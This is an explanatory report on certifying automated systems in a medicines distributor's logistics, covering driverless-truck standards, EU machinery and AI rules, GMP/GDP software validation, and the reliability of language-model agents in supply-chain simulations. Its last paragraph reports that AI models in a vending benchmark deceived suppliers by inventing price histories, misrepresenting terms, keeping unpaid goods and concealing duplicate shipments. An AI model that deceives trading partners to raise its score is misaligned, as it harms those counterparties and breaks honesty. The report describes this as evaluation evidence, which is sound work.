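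If nobody notices a failure until the annual service, the truck keeps encountering people in the meantime, and about nine in ten failures end in a collision. The fleet would then have between 0.11 and 1.1 collisions a year, more than 50 times as many, although the performance level on the certificate is the same.

Collisions can also happen when every safety function works. Suppose somebody steps out inside a truck's stopping distance once every 10,000 truck-hours, or 120 times a year across the fleet. If the trucks hit one in a hundred of these people, the fleet would have 1.2 such collisions a year. For this distributor, mirrors at the ends of racks might prevent more injuries than a better scanner.

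To establish a performance level, the maker normally calculates the failure rate from data on the components, so the result is only as accurate as those data. Measuring the rate by driving the trucks would take millions of failure-free hours, as in the earlier testing example.

### Testing the truck and preparing the warehouse

The second part of ISO 13849 covers validation, in which engineers check that the finished function meets its definition. For example, they can disconnect one of the two scanner channels and see whether the truck detects the fault and stops. ISO 3691-4 adds tests of people detection, stability and structural strength, and has an annex on how to verify each requirement.

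A truck that passes all this can still be unsafe in an unsuitable building. ISO states that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safety, and devotes another annex to preparing it. TÜV Rheinland reproduces part of a table from the 2020 edition, which allows a truck to travel at its rated speed if it has more than 500 millimetres of clearance on both sides and ahead, and its detection of people is active at level d. If the detection is muted, the limit falls to 0.3 metres a second, so a 30-metre aisle takes 100 seconds instead of the 15 it would take at 2 metres a second. The area also counts as a hazard zone that needs floor markings or extra warnings.

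Suppose that, six months after commissioning, the night shift starts storing pallets along one side of an aisle and the clearance shrinks to 300 millimetres. The truck has not changed, but the conditions that allowed it to travel at full speed no longer hold. The distributor can monitor these conditions, like the assumptions behind a proof, by comparing the trucks' scans of the aisle with the layout at commissioning.

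In the United States, the R15.08 standard for mobile robots has separate parts for the manufacturer, the integrator who installs the system and the user, according to *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025). The user's duties are often routine. For example, the *Checkliste Fahrerlose Transportsysteme* from AUVA, the Austrian accident insurer, includes questions on whether operating and maintenance staff receive regular training and whether the hazard assessment covers the charging stations.

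### Who signs

The manufacturer of an ordinary driverless truck sold in the EU signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. A testing company's certificate can support the declaration, but the law generally doesn't require one for this type of machine.

The EU's Machinery Directive does not require manufacturers to use ISO 3691-4. An annex to the European version, reproduced in ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 3691-4* (2024), describes the standard as one voluntary way to meet the directive's essential requirements. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that chooses a different design must show compliance another way.

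The standard is also being revised. A 12-week ballot on the draft revision opened on 17 June 2026, according to DPS's *ISO/DIS 3691-4* (2026), an entry in the Albanian standards catalogue. DIN's *ISO/DIS 3691-4* (2026) gives 9 September as the end of the public enquiry in Germany. Even if the ballot succeeds, comments will have to be resolved before publication. In late July, the Serbian catalogue, ISS's *ISO 3691-4:2023* (2023), listed the 2023 edition as current but due for revision.

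The catalogues give different scopes for the draft. The Estonian entry, EVS's *prEN ISO 3691-4* (2026), repeats the scope of the 2023 edition, as the Albanian page does. The Finnish entry, SFS's *ISO/DIS 3691-4* (2026), has new wording that limits the standard to machines with at least three wheels in an industrial environment. If the Finnish entry is right and the final standard keeps that wording, a two-wheeled balancing robot or a humanoid that carries boxes would need a different standard. Until the revision is published, the distributor should order trucks that meet the 2023 edition and ask the maker what the draft would change.

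### What the certificate leaves out

In the one-lane aisle described earlier, two trucks met head-on and neither could move. Both would have detected an obstacle and stopped, as their safety functions require. Standing still is the safe state for a truck, so a completely deadlocked warehouse can still satisfy every performance level. The truck's certificate is therefore not evidence that the fleet will finish its work.

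It also does not cover route quality or dispatch priorities. A truck that drives 400 metres to reach a point 100 metres away passes the same tests as one that goes straight there, although it spends four times as long among pedestrians. If the fleet software leaves a pallet of insulin on a warm loading bay while it moves cardboard, patients may suffer even though none of the truck's safety functions has failed.

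The distributor should therefore keep the proofs about reservations and deadlock separate from the certificate, and check that the fleet software can't interfere with the safety functions. If that software tells a truck when it is in a fenced area and may mute its scanner, a wrong message could disable the detection of people. This small part of the software then belongs to the safety function and has to meet the same level. Keeping the decision on the truck, with its own sensor at the gate, may be cheaper than bringing a large dispatch program up to level d.

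The standard also doesn't address whether people feel safe. Howey and colleagues tested this with ten employees of a forklift manufacturer in Hamburg. An automated order picker drove towards each participant at up to 1.6 metres a second, slowed to 0.8 and steered around them. Participants squeezed a trigger when they felt threatened. They squeezed it in 75% of the closest passes and 20% of the widest. Most preferred a passing distance of 1.5 to 2 metres, measured to the centre of the truck.

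Ten people standing still are too small a sample to set a rule for warehouses. But earlier research cited in the paper found that people who feel unsafe near such vehicles hesitate or walk more slowly. A route planner that saves seconds by sending vehicles close to people might therefore lose that time, and the distributor would have to write the wider distance into its own specification.

### Letting a neural network detect people

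Conventional scanners detect people by measuring distances. A camera with a neural network could do more, such as tell a person from a pallet. VBG's *Personen und Objekterkennung in Gefahrenbereichen FFZ*, a guide from a German accident insurer, already covers AI-based cameras that detect people and can brake a forklift. However, a network may miss somebody even when all its hardware works perfectly.

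Suppose the network misses one person in 10,000. If each truck meets somebody every 50 hours, the fleet has 24,000 such encounters a year, and the network misses the person in 2.4 of them. That is 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per truck-hour, twice the upper limit of level d. To get below that limit, the network must miss fewer than one person in 20,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 independent tests without a miss.

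This conversion is only a rough guide, because ISO 13849 provides a method for calculating rates of component failure but no formula for a network's mistakes. Consecutive video frames of one worker are also not independent tests, and 60,000 pictures of people standing don't show how well the network performs when someone kneels to pick up a box.

International guidance on this problem is still new. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II requires additional methods to achieve the required properties, and engineers can identify those methods. For Class III, no such set of methods is known.

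The report also considers how the technology is used, since a network that stops the truck needs much stronger evidence than one that only suggests a route. A route planner that is separate from a conventional scanner is easy to certify, because the scanner protects people whatever route the planner chooses. If a camera with a trained network replaced the scanner, it would probably belong in Class II at best.

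TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements that a certifier could check a truck against. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to supply requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples, but it was still a draft in 2025. In the meantime, a maker who wants certification has to either agree with the assessor on what counts as enough evidence or keep a conventional scanner as the part that stops the truck. A truck that keeps the scanner seems much safer for a warehouse to buy.

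### The new European rules for machinery

EU Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Its first annex includes a list of products that an independent body must assess even if the maker follows a harmonised standard. The list includes safety components that use machine learning, have fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour and perform a safety function. It also includes machinery with such a system built in, though the independent body then needs to assess only that system. A driverless truck with a conventional scanner and a learned route planner would not normally be on the list.

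The term "self-evolving" is somewhat unclear. A camera that keeps learning from what it records in the warehouse plainly qualifies. If the maker trains a network once and then freezes it, the network doesn't change after sale, so the maker could argue that it falls outside the definition. But a frozen network can still miss a kneeling worker, so the distributor should want an independent assessment in either case.

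Until this summer, an AI safety component in a truck was subject to a second set of rules. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats such a component as high-risk if the product it belongs to requires third-party assessment. The Act's high-risk requirements apply together with the product laws listed in Section A of its first annex. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the remaining requirements have to come from the product law itself.

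The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

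In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were to blame. The confederation argues that the change replaces clear legal duties with rules nobody has written yet, and that standards can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee.

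The old arrangement could have made manufacturers do the same work twice. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. EUROGIP adds that the existing health and safety requirements for machinery still apply, and that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

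The duplication argument is weaker than it looks because, as the confederation points out, the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The preamble to the European Union's own amending regulation lists three articles that let companies combine their risk and quality management under the two laws.

The complaint about a two-year gap isn't entirely fair either, because the same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for products in Section A to 2 August 2028. If machinery had stayed there, its AI duties would have begun on the date by which the delegated acts must apply. The wait therefore comes from the postponement. The risk in moving machinery to Section B is that its duties, which would have started automatically in Section A, may arrive late or in a weaker form if the Commission is slow or drafts the delegated acts badly.

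Contrary to another claim in the article, the Machinery Regulation does contain some equivalent AI-specific obligations. Self-evolving control systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and must allow data about safety-related decisions to be recorded. However, the regulation has nothing comparable to the AI Act's rules on training data, and poor training data could easily be why a camera misses a worker in dark clothing.

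The regulation also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. Automatic emergency braking clearly fits, so the forklift in the article would lose protection only if lawmakers narrowed the definition further. The preamble excludes AI meant solely for optimisation, efficiency or convenience, which would cover most route planners. (Duties for planning software that isn't part of a machine are a separate matter.)

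Neither law directly solves another problem in the forklift example. The colleague steps out, and the 2020 clause on driverless trucks expressly excluded people who step into the path. A better camera might predict the step and slow the truck in advance, but its maker would then have to define how early it must predict the step and how many false alarms the warehouse will tolerate.

### Freight trucks on public roads

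ISO 3691-4 relies on trained staff, marked zones and a limited speed, none of which a driverless lorry has on a motorway. DGUV likewise assumes that technical and organisational measures can prevent harm better in restricted company areas than in public traffic.

Developers of driverless lorries therefore tend to rely on an assurance case, a structured argument like the one the distributor assembled for its insulin store. The best-known standard for such cases is UL 4600, published by the American standards body UL. Its third edition, in 2023, added material on lorries. The standard requires the developer to state its safety claims, argue for each one and supply evidence, and it lists many topics that the argument must address. It doesn't prescribe a particular scanner, test track or failure rate. An independent assessor then looks for gaps in the argument, and the developer has to keep checking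 the claims against experience on the road.

For example, the developer might claim that the lorry avoids broken-down vehicles on the hard shoulder. It could support this with tests of how far away the sensors detect a stopped car, simulations of the lane change and records from supervised driving. An assessor might then ask about an unlit car on a rainy night. The assessor has to judge whether the developer has thought of everything that matters, whereas someone certifying a warehouse truck can compare it with a list of requirements.

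Aurora, a US developer, published its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, and the supporting claims cover normal driving, safe responses to faults, continuous improvement, resistance to misuse and attacks, and the company's own trustworthiness. The public can read these claims but not most of the evidence. In April 2025, Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for driverless operation in Texas, and it soon began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab.

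By then, its lorries had driven about three million miles under supervision. Even without a fatal crash, that distance would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above one per million miles. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 60 million miles, the driving record alone couldn't rule out that the lorries were 60 times as dangerous. The case therefore has to depend heavily on simulation, engineering analysis and tests of individual abilities, and an outsider who can't see that evidence has little basis for judging the case.

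Within weeks of the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which makes the trucks. Aurora maintained that its system didn't need the person for safety. Texas law at the time did not require an official to approve the safety case before the trucks went driverless, so Aurora, which wanted to launch, decided for itself when the case was complete.

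## Certifying planning and ordering software

The program that reorders the distributor's insulin has no performance level because it doesn't control a vehicle that could hit someone. It can still harm patients by letting the insulin run out, and a program that controls releases can let through a batch that has been too warm. According to ARIA, quality decisions in medicine supply chains directly block or allow the movement of stock. In software, such a decision may just change one database field from "quarantined" to "released".

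A company that makes or distributes medicines must *validate* software like this, which means collecting documented evidence that the software does what the company intends. Inspectors review that evidence when they inspect the company, but they don't certify the software.

The EU's rules for making and distributing medicines do not require a formal proof that planning or ordering software decides correctly. Neither do the AI Act, the draft rules on AI in medicines manufacturing, or ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A customer's contract or the rules of another country or industry could require one.

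### Manufacturing or distribution?

Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) covers the making of medicines, including packaging and imports from outside the EU. Good Distribution Practice (GDP) covers wholesalers, who buy, store, supply and export medicines. Annex 11, on computerised systems, and the planned Annex 22, on AI, belong to the GMP guide.

The distributor therefore comes under GDP as long as it only buys, stores and ships within the EU. If it starts relabelling boxes, it needs a manufacturing authorisation, and GMP applies to that work. The software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026) points out that the binding duties come from EU legislation, while the GMP guide interprets them, so the annexes mostly use "should". A company can depart from the annexes, but it must convince an inspector that its own method is as good.

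### Validating software under Annex 11

If the insulin manufacturer uses a program to choose which finished batches go to which distributor, the current Annex 11, from 2011, applies. The manufacturer assesses the risks to patients, product quality and data, then writes down what the program must do and tests each requirement. Afterwards it controls every change to the program and periodically checks that the validation still holds.

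One requirement would be that the program never sends a customer a batch until it has been certified by a *Qualified Person*, the expert legally responsible for doing so. The tests should include edge cases, such as a batch with no status, or one whose certification is withdrawn while the program is preparing the shipment.

A formal proof could be useful because it would cover every possible order of these events. The manufacturer could file it as evidence for that requirement. An inspector would still ask who can edit the certification field, since the proof gives no assurance if a warehouse clerk can change the field by hand.

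Annex 11 also limits how autonomous the software can be. If a company records batch certification in a computer system, the system should allow only Qualified Persons to certify batches, using an electronic signature. Software can collect the test results and prepare the decision, but a person has to make it, however accurate the software is.

Another clause of Annex 11 calls for a second check on critical data entered by hand, either by another person or by validated electronic means. Such a check might have caught the error of the clerk who typed a demand of 25 units instead of 30, which a certificate of optimality would not have caught.

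The annex is under revision. The draft strengthens the requirements for specifications, supplier oversight, audit trails and security, according to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide Chapter 4, Annex 11 and New Annex 22*. The consultation drew around 2,900 comments. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported from an April conference that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected to finish reviewing them over the summer.

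### What Good Distribution Practice requires

The EU's 2013 GDP guidelines contain only a short passage on computerised systems. Before using a system, a wholesaler should show that it achieves the desired results accurately, consistently and reproducibly. The wholesaler also needs an up-to-date written description of the system, limits on who may enter or change data, backups, and a procedure for system failures.

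The rest of the guidelines matter at least as much to anyone who writes a specification for ordering software. For example, a wholesaler may buy medicines only from authorised suppliers and should approve each one before the first order. Suppose a purchasing agent finds insulin at 40% below the usual price from a company the wholesaler has never dealt with. The guidelines list unusual prices among the things to look into before dealing with a new supplier, since the product may be falsified, but an optimiser would count the low price as a saving. The wholesaler can set a simple rule that the software orders only from suppliers on a list that its quality staff maintain.

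Returns are more difficult because a wholesaler's *Responsible Person*, who answers for its compliance with GDP, has to approve any return to saleable stock. Refrigerated products also need evidence that the box stayed at the right temperature the whole time it was away.

The insulin program doesn't separate saleable boxes from returned ones that are waiting for approval. Suppose the store has 2,500 saleable boxes and 2,000 returned ones, with nothing on order. The program counts 4,500 boxes, which is above its threshold of 4,000, so it doesn't order, even though hospitals can get only 2,500. If it left returned boxes out entirely, it could order more than the store can hold, because they still take up space. It needs one count of the boxes the distributor can sell and another of all the boxes the store has to hold.

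The national medicines authority inspects the wholesaler and, if the wholesaler complies, issues it a GDP certificate. The inspector may look at the ordering software, but a vendor that calls its program "GDP-certified" is using the term loosely, because the certificate covers the wholesaler and not the software.

The 2013 guidelines don't mention AI, and new guidance for distributors seems likely to take some time. Paris lists serious non-compliance, planning inspections by risk, and checks for falsified medicines as the three tasks of a new European working group on GDP. None concerns decision-making software. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, list planned AI guidance for clinical development, drug safety monitoring and manufacturing, but none specifically for distribution. A proposed EU law on biotechnology would have EMA develop guidance on AI across the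 whole life of a medicine, which might eventually cover distribution.

### Annex 22 and the exclusion of generative models

The public version of Annex 22 is still the July 2025 draft, which EMA's inspectors' group wrote with PIC/S, an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates. The draft covers only models used in manufacturing that learned from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An optimiser whose rules were written by a person comes under Annex 11 alone.

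The draft allows a model in these critical uses only if it is *static*, meaning that it doesn't keep learning during use, and *deterministic*, meaning that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. A frozen network that always reports a 12% risk of a stockout for the same data would qualify. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For non-critical uses, such as summarising a supplier's complaint, qualified staff should always be responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

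These conditions don't quite match the risk. One of the shields described earlier chooses at random between a learned policy's action and a safer one to keep the overall risk within a budget. The draft would exclude it because the same stock could lead to different orders. A deterministic model meets the condition even if it makes the same mistake every time. The rule does help investigators, who can rerun a deterministic model after a complaint and see exactly what it did, but storing the random numbers would let them do the same with the shield.

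The draft excludes language models by name, even if they are static and deterministic. A company could in principle freeze a language model and make it always choose the most likely next word, which might satisfy both conditions.

#### The evidence for a permitted model

Suppose a manufacturer wants a trained model to sort temperature logs into "acceptable" and "needs assessment". Under the draft, the manufacturer must first describe the model's intended use and the full range of its inputs, including rare ones. An expert in the process sets the acceptance criteria before testing starts, and the model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

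If staff currently miss one bad log in 200, the model must not miss bad logs more often than that. To show this with 95% confidence, the manufacturer has to test the model on about 600 bad logs, and the model has to catch them all. The draft doesn't set a confidence level, so the manufacturer has to justify its choice. The draft also requires enough data for each subgroup. If vaccines, insulin and frozen products each count as a subgroup, the total rises to 1,800 bad logs. The manufacturer also has to know what share of bad logs its staff miss, which it may never have measured.

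The model's developers should not have access to the test data, and the manufacturer should record how often it uses each test set, because repeated testing makes it more likely that a poor model passes by chance. A model that misses one bad log in 150 is worse than the staff and has only a 2% chance of passing the 600-log test. If the developers try 20 such versions on the same logs, and the versions' mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 31%.

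The remaining requirements concern explanation, uncertainty and operation. The system should record which features of the input led to each decision, and reviewers should check that those features make sense. If the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it answer "undecided". After deployment, the manufacturer monitors the model's performance and inputs for changes, and assesses after every change whether to test the model again.

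A manufacturer can test less if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to train and monitor that person, and may need every output reviewed. If the distributor spent three minutes reviewing each of its proposed purchasing agent's 1,000 daily orders, the reviews would take 50 hours a day, or more than six full-time staff. Many of the professionals interviewed for the ARIA report wanted to approve AI decisions before they took effect. The report argues that such checks help but are not enough if AI is to act at speed or scale.

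#### Will the exclusion survive?

EMA is reconsidering the exclusion. Many respondents to the consultation objected to a categorical ban and preferred an approach based on the risk of each use. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for an expert workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, lists the questions it put to the experts, including what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, how guardrails stay effective when the model behind them changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. These questions are basic, so the final text may not simply drop the exclusion.

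In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) argues that lifting the ban would make little difference, because language models would struggle with the other requirements. Nobody outside the developer knows what data a model has seen, so a company can't easily prove that its test data are independent. A model's explanations are rationalisations after the fact, and its probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true.

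The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the draft allows a company to collect test data after training. A model frozen last year can't have been trained on this year's temperature logs. This works only if the company knows exactly which version it is using and can keep using it. The objections about explanations and confidence seem much harder to answer.

According to the June minutes, publication is planned for early 2027. Scilife, a vendor of quality software, reports that the inspectors' work plan schedules the final text to go to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. On 23 September, PIC/S (2026) announced a revision of its own GMP guide, which it described as a change to the annex on reference and retention samples.

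Even if the exclusion is kept, it won't apply to the distributor's purchasing agent, because the annex doesn't cover distribution. The manufacturers that supply the distributor may still write similar conditions into their contracts.

### Which logistics software the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act classifies software by its use. It treats AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III as high-risk. Two of the listed uses matter most in logistics.

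The first is managing workers, where AI is high-risk if a company intends it to allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. A program that gives the next order to the nearest free picker probably falls outside this, since it uses only location, but one that gives urgent orders to whoever was fastest last week is on the list. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, and ranking pickers by speed is profiling. Software that assigns jobs to driverless trucks is not on the list, because it does not manage workers.

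The second is safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, such as AI that lowers the speed limit on a motorway when it detects an accident. The distributor's route planner chooses routes but doesn't manage road traffic.

This summer's amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limits the exemption described earlier for optimisation tools. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. Read alone, that limit seems to cover software that orders insulin, since patients may suffer if the store runs out.

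But a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a regulated product that needs third-party assessment, or to one of the listed kinds of infrastructure: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list omits the supply of medicines, such as insulin for a hospital, although another part of it covers software that dispatches ambulances. Ordinary stock planning therefore stays outside the high-risk rules even when patients depend on it, so the Act protects the distributor's pickers from a bad algorithm more directly than it protects patients.

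The requirements for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 as originally planned. The European Union attributes the amendments partly to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. For both logistics uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself and signs the declaration of conformity. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

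A system on the market before that date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Two warehouses could therefore use equivalent task allocation software under different rules if one vendor released its product in November 2027 and the other in January 2028.

The Act doesn't exclude generative models from high-risk uses, but a company can become responsible for a high-risk system without intending to. Suppose the distributor buys a general AI assistant to write emails, and a shift manager starts using it to allocate work according to picking speed. The distributor may then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties above. Under the amendment, the original vendor must supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The distributor should check the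 contract for such a clause before anyone uses the assistant this way.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor from a certification body checks that the organisation has named who is responsible for its AI systems, assessed their risks and their effects on people, and chosen controls and put them into practice. The auditor also looks at internal audits and at how the organisation corrects problems. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly audits in between.

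The auditor doesn't recalculate any orders, and the organisation decides how much risk to accept, within its legal duties. A distributor whose purchasing agent places a bad order every ten days could still obtain the certificate if it had assessed this risk, decided how to deal with it and kept the records. The certificate alone doesn't show that a system meets the AI Act's requirements.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Evidence | Who signs | Generative models |
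|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMP Annex 11 (2011) | Computer systems used in making medicines | Risk assessment, requirements, tests, change records | The manufacturer approves the validation; a Qualified Person certifies each batch | Not mentioned |
| GMP Annex 22 (draft, July 2025) | Trained models in critical manufacturing uses | Intended use, acceptance criteria, independent tests, monitoring | The manufacturer; a process expert is responsible for the criteria | Excluded from critical uses; EMA is reconsidering |
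| GDP guidelines (2013) | A wholesaler's whole operation, including its software | Validation, system description, procedures for failures | The authority certifies the wholesaler; the Responsible Person approves returns to stock | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses (from 2 December 2027) | AI for managing workers or for road traffic safety, among others | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight | The provider, for both logistics uses | Allowed if they meet the requirements |
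| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages AI | Policies, risk and impact assessments, controls, internal audits | A certification body | Allowed |

### Does the certificate only reward paperwork?

Critics object that management standards reward good records rather than good decisions. A distributor with excellent records and an unreliable agent could get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, while one with a formally proved ordering program but few records would fail. According to an ARIA report written by HASH, compliance requirements in the medicines industry reinforce slow, document-heavy processes that put traceability ahead of speed and adaptability. HASH has a commercial interest in this criticism, but most people who have closed a quality investigation would agree with it.

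Some certification paperwork prevents real failures. Suppose a distributor tests its purchasing agent on 30,000 orders and finds no serious error, which supports an error rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The vendor then replaces the language model behind the agent. The test results now apply to a system that is no longer in use, and without change control, nobody at the distributor may know. Change control requires a named person to decide whether the new version may place orders before it has passed the tests again.

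This seems a good reason to have a management system, but a weaker reason to trust the certificate. The standard requires the distributor to control changes, but it doesn't specify how many tests to run. At 1,000 orders a day, collecting 30,000 tests from normal operation takes a month, so if the vendor updates the model every three weeks, the distributor never finishes testing any version. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the distributor should ask for the agent's last three change records and check whether the test results are dated before or after each new version started ordering.

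## How generative agents perform in supply chains, and why the usual proofs do not carry over

The distributor's proposed purchasing agent would read suppliers' emails and price lists, decide what to buy and place the orders. Similar software can ask carriers for freight rates, answer a supplier chasing a payment, or move a delivery to another day. In each of these jobs, the agent can either draft something for a person to approve or act alone. An agent acting alone can commit the distributor to a contract at a bad freight rate, whereas a bad draft of a counter-offer wastes only a few minutes of a buyer's time.

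### Agents that advise

BCG's *From Copilots to Enterprise Transformation* (2026) describes a shift over about 18 months from copilots and chatbots to systems that carry out multi-step tasks. BCG, a consultancy, sells advice on such projects, and vendors such as Pactum, which sells negotiating bots, have a similar commercial interest.

*Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that advises planners at JD.com, one of China's largest online retailers. When asked for the computer department's November sales plan, the agent retrieves the department's written procedure, splits the request into tasks, writes database queries to fetch past sales and writes short programs to analyse them. It revises the list of remaining tasks after completing each one, then gives the planners a recommendation.

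After the deployment, weekly analysis time fell by about 40% and stock availability rose by 2–3%. The share of plans with a deviation below 5% rose by 22%, but it is unclear whether this means per cent or percentage points. A share that started at 50% could now be 61% or 72%. Qi and colleagues compare these results with those from before the deployment, not with planners working without the agent during the same weeks, so a quieter season could explain part of the gain. They don't name the model or report how much its plans differ when it gets the same request twice.

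In the worked example, the agent recommends raising the holiday promotion budget by 150% and predicts about 15% more sales. The preceding analysis contains only general findings, such as stable growth and a slight fall in page views, and no calculation that produces either number. The example is only an illustration, but a planner who received such a recommendation should ask where the 15% came from.

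### Thirty games with the same demand

The *beer distribution game* is a well-known exercise from MIT. Every week, a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor each decide how much to order from the next stage up the chain, and a factory decides how much to make. Deliveries take time, and each player pays for unsold stock and for orders it can't fill yet. Customers buy four units a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Players who run short tend to order far too much, and the swings in orders grow with each stage up the chain. Researchers call this the bullwhip effect.

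Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had language models play all four roles. Each model played the 25-week game 30 times, with the same customer demand and instructions. The table's last column gives the standard deviation of the cost as a share of the average.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games | Variation between games |
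|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

These models date from 2025, so the figures don't cover the best agents available in autumn 2026. For each model, the worst game cost roughly twice as much as the average one, a gap that the average alone doesn't show.

Long and colleagues compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played the same game. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% below the students', and Qwen-3 4B's was 77% below. With the best settings, the saving reached 80%, up from the 67% in the team's earlier article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025). These percentages imply that an average student team had costs of roughly 5,900 to 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst game therefore cost at least 25% more than an average student game. (Students have bad games too,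 so it would be fairer to compare worst with worst.)

A program with fixed rules would place exactly the same orders in all 30 games. The language models didn't, and their orders differed more from game to game the further up the chain they were. Long and colleagues call this *agent bullwhip* and measure it with a ratio:

Ψₖ(t) = Var(order of company k in week t) / Var(order of company k − 1 in week t)

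Company k − 1 is one step closer to the customer. The variance is across the repeated games, not across weeks, and a ratio above 1 means the instability grows up the chain. If the ratio were 4 at every step, the standard deviation would double each time, from one unit at the retailer to eight at the factory.

With Qwen-3 4B, the spread increased up the chain and from week to week. An odd order in week 3 changes the stock in week 5, which changes the next order. The spread remained even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so changes in demand can't explain it.

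Long and colleagues found that taking the model's most common answer out of 10 or 100 per order left the games varying about as much as before. They blame systematic mistakes, such as ignoring stock already on its way. Voting removes mistakes that occur in only a few answers, but if 60% of the answers make the same mistake, a vote among 100 will choose it about 97% of the time.

Two other measures worked better. The first was a spending limit of twice total customer demand, which cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. Elsewhere in the paper, a budget limit saves the same model only 3%, so the savings may depend heavily on how the limit is set. A real company also doesn't know total demand in advance.

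The other measure was to train the model further on simulated games, using costs from the whole chain. This reduced the average cost to 952, the highest to 1,353 and the variation to 13%. But when the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each trained a separate model on their own costs, the results were worse than with no extra training. In a real supply chain, these are usually separate companies that may not want to share their costs.

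### What a good average leaves out

Suppose the purchasing agent saves £5 on each of its 1,000 daily orders, but one order in 10,000 loses £40,000. Every ten days, the distributor saves £50,000 and loses £40,000 on average, for a net gain of £10,000. A finance director might accept that, but a hospital might not if the bad order was for its insulin.

Vilkinsons told ARIA that 99% accuracy is acceptable for a sales tool that might get a name wrong, but not when an error could leave a hospital out of stock. At 99% accuracy, the distributor would have ten wrong orders a day.

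Even the highest cost in 30 games isn't a worst case. If a disaster happens in one game out of 100, there is a 74% chance that 30 games won't include it.

### Agents that run shops

*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, covers a longer period and messier work than the beer game. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries run late and customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

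In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, give or take $1,074. Claude Opus 5, released in July, averaged $11,182, give or take $2,094. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, which made the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the leader's balance. That estimate is not based on results from human players.

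How the agents earned the money matters to anyone who might trade with them. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three September models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol's balance of $14,428 was the second highest of any model tested.

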